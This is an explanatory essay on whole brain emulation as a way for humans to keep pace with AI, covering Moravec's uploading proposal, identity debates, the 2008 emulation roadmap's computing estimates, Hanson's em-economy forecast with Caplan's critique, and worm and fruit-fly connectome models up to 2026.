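# Whole brain emulation as a way for humans to keep pace with AI

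## From Moravec's proposal to the 2008 roadmap

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in great detail, then use the scan to build a software model that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation of a specific person is called an upload, and making one is called uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Since the 1980s, though, some writers have recommended uploading as the way for people to keep up with machines that would otherwise outthink them. Whether that is good advice depends on whether uploading could be developed in time and whether it would put humans level with artificial intelligence (AI).

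An emulation has to produce the same outputs as the original in the same way, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one, because it would contain a working copy of whatever held the memory in the brain.

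Neurons are nerve cells that signal in brief electrical pulses called spikes. They pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Emulation researchers use round figures of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses for the human brain.

To emulate a brain, researchers need a scan of it, and present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people then correct its mistakes (proofreading). The scan shows how the brain is wired but not how its parts behave, so researchers also need a neuron model, the equations for how a simulated neuron responds to its inputs. The simplest kind adds up incoming signals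 and fires at a threshold, while more elaborate kinds track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The model must also include rules for how synapses and neurons change (plasticity), because brains learn through these changes and an upload without them could not form new lasting memories. Finally, researchers need a computer powerful enough to run the emulation and a simulated or robotic body for it to act through.

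Whole brain emulation requires little or no understanding of how brains produce thought. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose definitions researchers still use, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explicitly hypothesized that a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect each other should be enough to produce intelligence. They counted this as an advantage over AI research, which in 2008 had no clear way to measure how far it was from success.

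### Moravec's argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Its first sentence, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, forecast that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years". Moravec expected robots to go on to surpass human intelligence, because biological evolution works by blind trial and error over millions of years, whereas machine designers build on each other's results within a decade.

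Moravec did not oppose ultra-intelligent machines, but he did not want to be left out. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book, Moravec (1989) saw little point in a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He rejected two alternatives to uploading. Genetic engineers could breed cleverer people, but those people would still be made of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures, and would think with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second, when computer components already switched billions of times. A surgeon could transplant a human brain into a robot body, but that would keep the brain, which he saw as the biggest handicap, so he concluded that the mind had to be moved out of it.

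Moravec's book describes how a mind might be moved into a computer. The patient is awake, with the skull anaesthetised but not the brain. A robot surgeon rests a hand on the brain's surface, and instruments in the hand map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. Using these measurements and a general knowledge of human neural architecture, the surgeon writes a program that models that layer of tissue and runs it on a computer beside the bed. Surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two nearly agree. The patient is then given a button that, while held down, makes electrodes in the hand override the living tissue and send the program's output to the neighbouring cells instead. The patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the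 connection permanent, removes the redundant layer, and repeats the process on the next. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient continues in a new body.

With that done, the patient can turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster, make backup copies, and edit inconvenient traits such as a low threshold for boredom. Moravec thought people could keep up this way, but he acknowledged that uploads would take on so many of other people's memories and skills that they would end up remembering mostly other lives. In a 1993 passage that the critic Filiss quotes in *Uploading*, Moravec went further, suggesting that uploads competing with AIs might buy better mental parts from them, piece by piece, until the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". On that account, people would keep pace with AIs by becoming AIs themselves.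 In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) similarly worried that immortality might amount to extinction for a species that has built its hopes and its art around dying.

The hope of uploading has lasted. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a recent Silicon Valley dinner attended by AI workers. The host told them that their generation was the last that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could now upload themselves instead.

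### Is the upload the same person?

The obvious objection is that the thing that wakes up in the new body is a copy. Moravec (1986) took this objection seriously in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, an essay that already contained a version of the surgery. On the objectors' view, the copy is a self-deluded impostor, and a process that destroys the original has killed someone. Moravec called this view "body identity" because it ties a person to the material of one body. He held "pattern identity" instead, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly."

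He argued for it by analogy with a message. If the sentence "I am not jelly" is printed in ten thousand books, there is still only one message, and it survives until the last copy is destroyed. Likewise, two copies of a person are one person at the moment of copying, and if either is destroyed right away, nobody has died. But if both live separate lives for a year, they become two people, and destroying one is murder.

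The analogy assumes that a person, like a message, can exist in many places at once, which is the point in dispute. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that could have many instances, as a book has many copies, and that the leading theories of personal identity all treat a mind as one concrete thing. Moravec would presumably have accepted that a mind is an abstract object, but many people won't.

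In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) defends uploading and separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. He addresses the first with a thought experiment about gradual replacement, much like Moravec's surgery. Tiny devices replace a patient's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what its neuron did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished all at once, a single neuron, or some still smaller part, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, there would be people who had lost half their experience but sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout, in which case the finished upload would be conscious too. The argument assumes that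 a device can copy a neuron's behaviour perfectly, which nobody has tested at scale, and a critic who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can still insist that one of the two outcomes would occur.

Chalmers points out that none of this settles the second worry, because a perfect twin would have the same kind of conscious experience as he does and still not be him. Suppose a scan leaves the original, "BioDave", alive alongside the upload, "DigiDave". Most people would say that Dave is BioDave, who keeps the house and the friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave would change that. One response is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, so DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave is gone. This has the awkward consequence that whether someone survives can depend on what happens to somebody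 else. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

Gradual replacement also appeals to people because there is no moment at which the patient obviously dies. Many who regard scan-and-copy as death accept the slow version, although some philosophers reply that slowness makes no difference. Moravec's surgeon reads living tissue layer by layer. Sandberg and Bostrom judged this kind of scanning harder than slicing up a preserved brain, which is the method closest to working but reassures people least.

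Philosophers disagree about what a person can survive. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. One question concerned a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling that survival, 40 per cent called it death, and the rest gave some other answer. Surviving an upload requires a further assumption, because the teletransporter rebuilds a brain made of cells and an upload does not.

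*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* also raises a problem for those who side with Moravec. It argues that uploading looks possible only if a person is nothing more than certain patterns, but that on this view, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, personal survival is no longer what matters. Anyone who accepts the view therefore loses their reason for wanting to upload.

Whether people can keep pace with AI by uploading themselves depends on whether the copy is the same person as the original. If it is someone else, a woman who has her brain scanned to keep up with AI dies, and a fast new person has her memories. Society might still gain from having such people in it, since an employer or a government could deal with an upload without settling who it was. But Moravec offered his readers a way for "you and I, personally" to take part, and that is possible only if pattern identity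 is true.

### How much computing is a brain worth?

Moravec also tried to work out when machines would match people, starting from the retina. This sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye is the best understood large piece of the human nervous system, and robot vision programs do a comparable job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on one patch of the image (an edge, say, or a movement) roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed at least 100 computer instructions to work out one such report. So:

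1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up his figure for the retina. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10^13, or ten trillion, instructions a second. That was 10,000 times the power of the Cray 2, then among the fastest supercomputers. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years, around 2010, and a personal computer in forty.

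The multiplier is the least certain part of the estimate, since scaling by neuron count alone gives 10^12 and scaling by volume alone gives 10^14. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec switched to volume and raised the figure to 10^14. As support, he cited Deep Blue, the machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. That efficiency figure is more a number chosen to fit the estimate than independent evidence for it.

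Hardware advanced slightly faster than Moravec had predicted. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) noted that several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech had assembled from 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars. None of them produced a human-level mind. The robot vehicles Moravec was then helping to build ran on about a billion operations a second, which he rated at the brainpower of a guppy. The general-purpose robots he had expected around 2000 had not appeared, and his *Rise of the Robots* moved the date at which robot brains would *start* to rival ours to 2050. In 1989 he also expected the conventional AI industry to be selling "superb intellectual capabilities" by 2030, before there were robots able to use them, and by late 2026 AI programs do expert work in many fields. The machines he wanted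 people to keep up with are roughly on his schedule, but the surgery he proposed for doing so is not.

### The 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made Moravec's proposal specific enough for engineers to dispute. They held a workshop in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing, and published the roadmap the following year. They left consciousness and identity aside and asked how much detail an emulation would need.

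Their answer is a scale of eleven levels of detail. At the top, a model represents the mind as a few hundred abstract modules, as classic AI programs did. Further down come whole brain regions, then populations of neurons whose activity the model averages over time. Level 4, the spiking neural network, includes every neuron, every synapse and the timing of individual pulses. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each cell into small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion channels in each. Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of the chemicals that cells use for signalling and metabolism. Below that are proteins, single molecules and finally quantum states. Lower levels require more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. Nobody knows how to write down what a brain region does, whereas basic mechanics is well understood, but simulating a brain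 molecule by molecule would need an absurdly powerful computer.

Emulation is feasible only if the brain has an intermediate level below which the details no longer affect the levels above. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a program that imitates an old machine can work with the machine's bits and ignore the currents in its circuits. Emulation would fail if brains turned out to lack scale separation, as turbulent fluids do.

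In an informal poll at the workshop, whose report thanks thirteen participants, the rough consensus was that emulation would require a level of detail between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that a first emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9. The neuroscientist John Fiala argued that anything coarser than level 4 would lose what makes one brain different from another, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and the randomness of synapses. Going no deeper than the consensus range is reasonable if the chemistry of a synapse can be reduced to a simpler rule for how strongly it passes signals on, but nobody had shown that it can. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

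For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the first year when a million dollars would buy it. They gave two dates, one based on the faster trend in supercomputer prices and one based on the slower trend in ordinary computer prices.

| Level | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Processing for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Processing for $1 million, ordinary computers |
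|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |

At level 5, 10^15 compartments, each taking 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, require 10^22 operations a second. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and a hundred chemicals in each. The level 4 inputs are 10^15 synapses, ten operations each per step and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19, ten times the published total. The discrepancy matters less than it might, because an extra factor of ten adds only about four to six years on the roadmap's trends, and the roadmap claims no better than order-of-magnitude accuracy.

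Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. This holds if computing follows the supercomputer trend. On the slower trend, it requires a project that can spend a billion dollars on hardware, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049. Both trends assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate, and the dates cover only processing power, not progress in brain scanning.

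Moravec's 10^14 is a ten-thousandth of the lowest entry in the table. He was estimating the computing needed to match what a brain achieves, which is far less than the amount needed to copy how the brain does it. His hundred instructions detect an edge in an image by whatever method suits a computer, without modeling any of the retina's roughly 100 million cells. Spread over the brain, his figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He meant efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons together. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore place his estimate at level 3, with the averaged populations.

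In Moravec's proposal, a surgeon copies brain tissue, pulse by pulse, onto a computer that Moravec describes as human-equivalent. By the roadmap's figures, that computer is much too small. The 1986 version partly addresses this by having the surgeon occasionally merge several simulated clumps of neurons into one more efficient program. But merging them requires knowing what the clumps do, and emulation was supposed to work without that knowledge.

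The ten-thousandfold gap between the two estimates also affects whether uploading could help people keep pace with AI. On the roadmap's two trends, the price of computing takes between fifteen and twenty-six years to fall by that factor. If both estimates are roughly right, engineers can afford a computer able to match a human mind a couple of decades before anyone can afford one able to run an upload. That would give AI a head start of the same length, although cheap hardware does not produce an AI by itself, as the early 2000s showed.

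## Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulated people, 1994 to 2016

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) thought it rather likely that computers would become as powerful as brains before anyone knew how to program one to think. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, had spent nine years in AI research. He suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest tasks engineers would ever face, and that copying one might be easier. Programmers can move software to a new kind of machine without understanding how the software works, if they know the programming language. Hanson expected that researchers could do the same with brains once they had good models of the brain's smallest working parts.

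Moravec had asked what uploading would do for the person who uploaded. Hanson asked what it would do to wages.

### Why wages fall to the price of hardware

Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which will have all her training but not her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life will be worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage covers the cost of running the copy plus some minimum standard of living. If the wage is far above that, she may agree even if the copy has to start life in debt for its own hardware. She has the same reason to agree to further copies until the wage has dropped to the minimum she would accept for a copy.

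Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 human lawyers each earn $150,000 a year and that clients spend $1.5 billion a year on contracts regardless of how many lawyers there are. Running an upload costs $20,000 a year. Ann, the first lawyer to upload, thinks a copy's life is worth living if it has another $5,000 a year. Lenders finance copies of her until there are 60,000 lawyers earning $25,000 each. By then, the human lawyers, who have to buy food and pay rent, have mostly left the trade. Then Bob uploads. He is content with $1,000 above running costs, so his copies replace Ann's and push the wage down to $21,000. If the price of hardware then halves, Bob's copies are as skilled as before, but running each one costs $10,000 and the wage falls to $11,000.

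Most people might refuse to be copied on these terms, but their wages would still fall. Each trade needs only a few willing uploads, as long as there are enough that they can't collude to demand higher pay. If no upload knows a trade, copies can borrow money to learn it. Hanson expected some delays. Early uploads would have poor bodies or none, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People also learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time.

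Falling wages also mean that the uploads who multiply are capable people who value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson thought lenders would seek out those with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. He expected such uploads to see the end of a short-lived copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he calls emulated workers "ems". He assumes that cheap ems will arrive, within perhaps a century, before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent in any case, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016).

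*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, gives Hanson's figure for the number of people who would supply the ems as a few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand, chosen mostly from the most productive people alive. Each would give rise to a clan of perhaps billions of copies. The book puts the typical em's speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, though a later estimate of how fast an emulation could run is far lower. In the book's scenario, most ems work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, and most are temporary copies that last only for a short task. Alexander explains that an employer could give one em a permanent holiday, make a thousand copies of her every morning, work them for a day and delete them, so that nearly all the ems at work would remember a life of leisure.

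Hanson's boldest forecast in the book is about economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he chose one month as his working figure for the em economy's doubling time. He based this partly on how quickly machines can make more machines. Some 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also based it on past changes in growth rates. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

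Bryan Caplan, an economist who admires much of Hanson's other work, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a critique on Econlib (2016). He pointed to zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson replied, in an exchange on Econlib (2016), that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that competition would reward whichever city or nation cleared the obstacles first. But, as Caplan answered, faster growth runs into more obstacles in less time. A printer that can copy itself in five weeks also doesn't show that a whole economy could do the same, and two earlier jumps in growth are a small sample. The one-month doubling time is better read as an illustration than as a prediction.

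An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a calendar month as about 83 years, so a typical em would see the economy grow more slowly than ours does. Hanson expected the em era to last a year or two in human time before something else replaced it.

### What happens to everyone else

People who stay biological cannot compete for work with an emulated lawyer who is a thousand times faster and will work for the price of her electricity, so they live on what they own. Hanson's case for optimism is that humans start out owning everything the em economy grows from, so even if their wages vanish, gains on their shares, land and patents should more than make up for the loss. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 of savings that kept up with it would become about $41 million in a year, but at the growth Caplan could imagine, the same savings would earn less than $1,000. The argument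 that humans lose their wages works at any rate of growth, but a person with modest savings gets a comfortable retirement only if growth is extremely fast. A person with no savings gets nothing either way, unless a government taxes the ems and shares out the money, which Hanson preferred to banning them.

Caplan thought the book was too gloomy about these humans in one respect. He wrote that they would be rich shareholders, and that nobody says workers "dominate" their company's shareholders. Hanson replied in their Econlib exchange that he had borrowed the wording from people who heard his talks. These listeners minded that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while.

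Hanson hoped that ems would leave humans' property alone for the same reason that people today don't rob all the retirees. Everyone relies on the same legal and financial system, and ems would have retirees of their own. Caplan replied that a human year contains millennia of em history. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the risk would be about 40 per cent per human year. That requires about a hundred generations. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be only forty, and the risk would be 18 per cent. Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent, but even a very stable em society would have a long time in which that stability could fail. Hanson conceded that he was offering "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee.

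In Hanson's forecast, some copied humans would keep pace with the fastest minds, but most humans would be retired, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped to follow Moravec's advice. If a thousand people supply all the ems, that is about one person in eight million. The rest could perhaps upload later, but Hanson thought the first few dozen uploads might take almost every job before others had a chance. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, a message to a mailing list, argued that most of the first uploads would be corporate projects, which would be profitable well before ordinary people could afford to upload without destroying their brains. He concluded that uploading should come sooner, because delay would make hardware cheaper and the first uploads' lead larger.

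The ems would not stay ahead of AI for long either. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that at past rates of progress, AI built without copying brains would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. But he argued that AI progress should speed up along with the economy. He counted three centuries as about twenty doublings of the economy, which would take only twenty months if the economy doubled every month.

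### Docile workers

Caplan's main complaint was about which people would become ems. Hanson reasons that ems will behave as humans do because they are copies of humans. Caplan asked why employers who could pick anyone wouldn't pick the most robot-like people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In another Econlib (2016) post, he estimated that if employers did this and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson's own essay partly supports Caplan's view in its remarks on lenders and pliable values.

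Hanson and Caplan argued mostly about slavery. Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was fierce, and that research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical jobs. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, who work without the threat of torture. Caplan pointed out that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He added that threats usually fail because owners can't tell how much each slave could produce, whereas the owner of a million copies of one worker would know exactly.

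Caplan is right about the research, though one weapons programme is weak evidence for his own view. The dispute comes down to whether an em could quit, and that would depend on law, which economics does little to explain. If Caplan is right, ems are no threat to humans, which is partly why he hoped for the age of em. But uploading would then not let people keep up with machines, because it would turn a few of the most obedient people into machines for the others to use.

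### What competition would strip away

Alexander liked the book and accepted most of its account of how an em economy would work, but he worried about where it would lead. Hanson allows that engineers could make small changes to em minds without fully understanding them, and suggests that productive ems might accept a change that suppresses sexual desire. Alexander, a psychiatrist, noted that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant already does this. He argued that an employer could also keep every worker on a simulated stimulant, with no body to suffer the side effects, and restore any who went wrong from a backup. Worse, whoever controlled an em's reward centre could make it want nothing except its current task. Nearly everyone might find such changes horrifying, but that would not prevent them, because the economy would need only the few people who agreed to them.

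Alexander saw this as a step towards an economy in which companies run by algorithms sell to each other and nobody is left who wants anything from it. He saw "almost no interesting difference" between such an economy and an em world that made full use of the changes. Moravec had expected uploads to give up their humanity by buying mental parts from AIs, whereas in Alexander's version they lose it by competing with each other, before any AI is involved.

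Hanson had considered some of this in 1994, when he wrote that someone would use drugs or even torture to change uploads' values if it worked, but suspected that ordinary human variety would supply enough willing workers without it. When a commenter on Caplan's critique suggested removing ems' self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that is responsible for self-awareness and can be removed while the rest keeps working. This is a reasonable reply to the commenter, but it doesn't address Alexander's examples, which leave the brain whole and only adjust it in ways that drugs can already partly achieve. In the book, Hanson argues more broadly that ems would mostly enjoy their lives, and that readers should try to see the era as its residents would before rejecting it. Alexander granted that such ems might be happy but still did not want their world to replace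 his.

### Would AI come first?

The assumption that ems come first was the weakest part of the forecast even in 2016. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level. Dividing twenty years by those fractions gives his two to four centuries. Alexander objected that AI researchers in formal surveys typically estimated under fifty years, and that Hanson had set these surveys aside in favour of informal conversations while asking no neuroscientists when emulation might be ready. He also doubted that copying biology is a short cut, since the Wright brothers took inspiration from birds but their aeroplane did not flap. A commenter on Overcoming Bias countered this sort of comparison by pointing out that people used carrier pigeons for millennia before they had planes. Hanson's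 case for ems similarly depends on people being able to use a brain without knowing how to build one. But pigeons can already fly, whereas engineers would have to get an emulation working before anyone could use it.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, but less on how likely that was. The writer Calum Chace found his confidence about AI dogmatic. Hanson replied in another Overcoming Bias post, *Chace on Age of Em*, that betting on one order of events was no more dogmatic than betting on the other.

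Hanson (2026) still presented the scenario under the book's title and subtitle in *The Age of EM*, a talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. But his timetable for AI may have shortened. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared ems with large language models, and the episode's list of topics includes full human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years". If that is his own estimate, AI and ems would arrive at about the same time, and the book's assumption about which comes first would have roughly even odds of being right.

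Events have weakened the assumption more than that suggests. In 1994 Hanson said that computers might beat people at many specific tasks without undermining his scenario, so long as human labour stayed valuable, and it still is. But AI programs now do expert work in many fields, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain. The researchers' figure of 5 to 10 per cent was a very poor guide to the following decade.

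The wage argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the copied worker having once been a person. An AI that can do a lawyer's job can be copied as cheaply as Ann, and pushes the wage down to its own running cost. If AI does come first, uploads will enter a labour market where that has already happened. By the estimates of Moravec and the 2008 roadmap, emulating a brain takes at least ten thousand times the computing needed to match what it does, so an upload would struggle to earn enough to cover its running cost. In 1994 Hanson advised readers who expected to live through an upload transition to save more and to own shares and property instead of relying on wages. He added in a footnote that they should do the same in case AI came first.

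## Brain maps and running models, from the worm to the 2026 fly

The first animal to have its whole nervous system mapped was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after fifteen years of work, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. White's team traced the neurons in coloured pen on printed micrographs because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate. The map combined sections from five different worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

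Modellers lack the numbers to put into the worm's neuron models, such as how strong each synapse is and how quickly each cell recovers after firing. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). Modellers get the missing numbers by adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings from a living animal, but the best recordings cover only about half the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while it is held still. Coverage drops below a third when the worm can crawl, because its head swings nearly twice its width every second and the software loses track of the cells. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had to borrow many of its ion-channel figures from other species. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it does not yet find its way to food or learn.

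Some animals with far more neurons than the worm are easier to record, which is Schons's reply to sceptics who often cite the worm as evidence that emulation is hopeless. In young zebrafish, for example, researchers have recorded about 80 per cent of the brain. A worm experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is more awkward for emulation. Researchers used light to switch on individual neurons and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Better recordings, unlike a better wiring map, would help modellers allow for this.

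### Mapping a fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, presented the connectome of a whole adult female brain, produced by an online project called FlyWire. Another team had already sliced and imaged the brain. FlyWire's researchers realigned the images, ran the tracing software and recruited proofreaders to rejoin neurons the software had broken up and separate ones it had fused. Fly laboratories started by proofreading the neurons they were studying, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest with help from volunteers. Proofreading took about 33 person-years. The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them.

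The neurons are more reliable than the synapses. When proofreaders rechecked 826 neurons, the new versions matched the old ones with a score of 99.2 per cent by volume. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but more than half have a receiving end that nobody has traced to a neuron, mostly because it sits on a fine twig that proofreaders did not reattach. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. The map includes no electrical junctions because the images are not sharp enough to show them.

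### Running the map

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They used one of the simplest neuron models available, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and an input *g*, which change as follows:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*_rest)) / 20 ms

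d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

In the first equation, the voltage returns towards its resting value of −52 millivolts unless input pushes it away. In the second, the input fades within a few milliseconds. When a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them if the firing neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires, resets and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

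The map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software predicted which chemical each neuron releases, which determined whether the model treated it as exciting or inhibiting others. The voltages and delays came from earlier work on flies. The 0.275 was the only value Shiu and colleagues were free to choose. They also assumed that every neuron behaves identically apart from its connections and stays silent until something drives it. The model ignores the shapes of neurons and the fly's internal states, such as hunger.

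Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When they made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. Even at the highest sugar setting, only 455 neurons fired, a small fraction of the virtual brain.

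The researchers then tested 106 types of neuron in real flies, which they had engineered so that light would switch on one chosen type. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four extended the proboscis anyway. Over all the experiments, 91 per cent of 164 predictions were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because most types of neuron have nothing to do with the proboscis, and someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right about 87 per cent of the 106. Without those 106 tests, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

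A correct prediction that biologists had not expected is a better sign. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons sensitive to low levels of salt attracts flies to it. In the model, these neurons instead suppressed feeding on weak sugar but could not stop feeding on strong sugar, and real flies behaved the same way. But the model missed a cell type that probably works by silencing other inhibitory neurons, which has no effect in a model where those neurons are already silent. It also missed one that seems to signal with neuropeptides, slower chemical messengers that the model leaves out.

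So a wiring map and one adjustable number can predict a good deal about a reflex. Feeding was a convenient reflex to test, though, because the circuit from tongue to muscle lies entirely within the brain. The neurons that control a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and FlyWire does not cover it.

A second map, described in the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, with brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck. The published version followed on 3 September 2026. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an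 hour per neuron, roughly the same as for FlyWire, although the second map was bigger and more useful.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where a researcher who helped create the 2024 fly model now works, made a video of a virtual fly. The fly followed a smell towards food, stopped to groom when virtual dust built up on it, and ate. A co-founder posted the video, and the chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views.

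Even the Carboncopies Foundation, which advocates brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The fly's body was existing software with built-in routines for walking and grooming. Shiu and colleagues' model served as the brain, but it only switched these routines on and off. The glowing neurons beside the fly in the video came from a different model, of the fly's visual system, which other researchers had trained to perform a task. Carboncopies argued that with a body this capable, even a random signal could be made to look like fly behaviour, and that the virtual world was so simple that there may have been only one thing to do at any moment.

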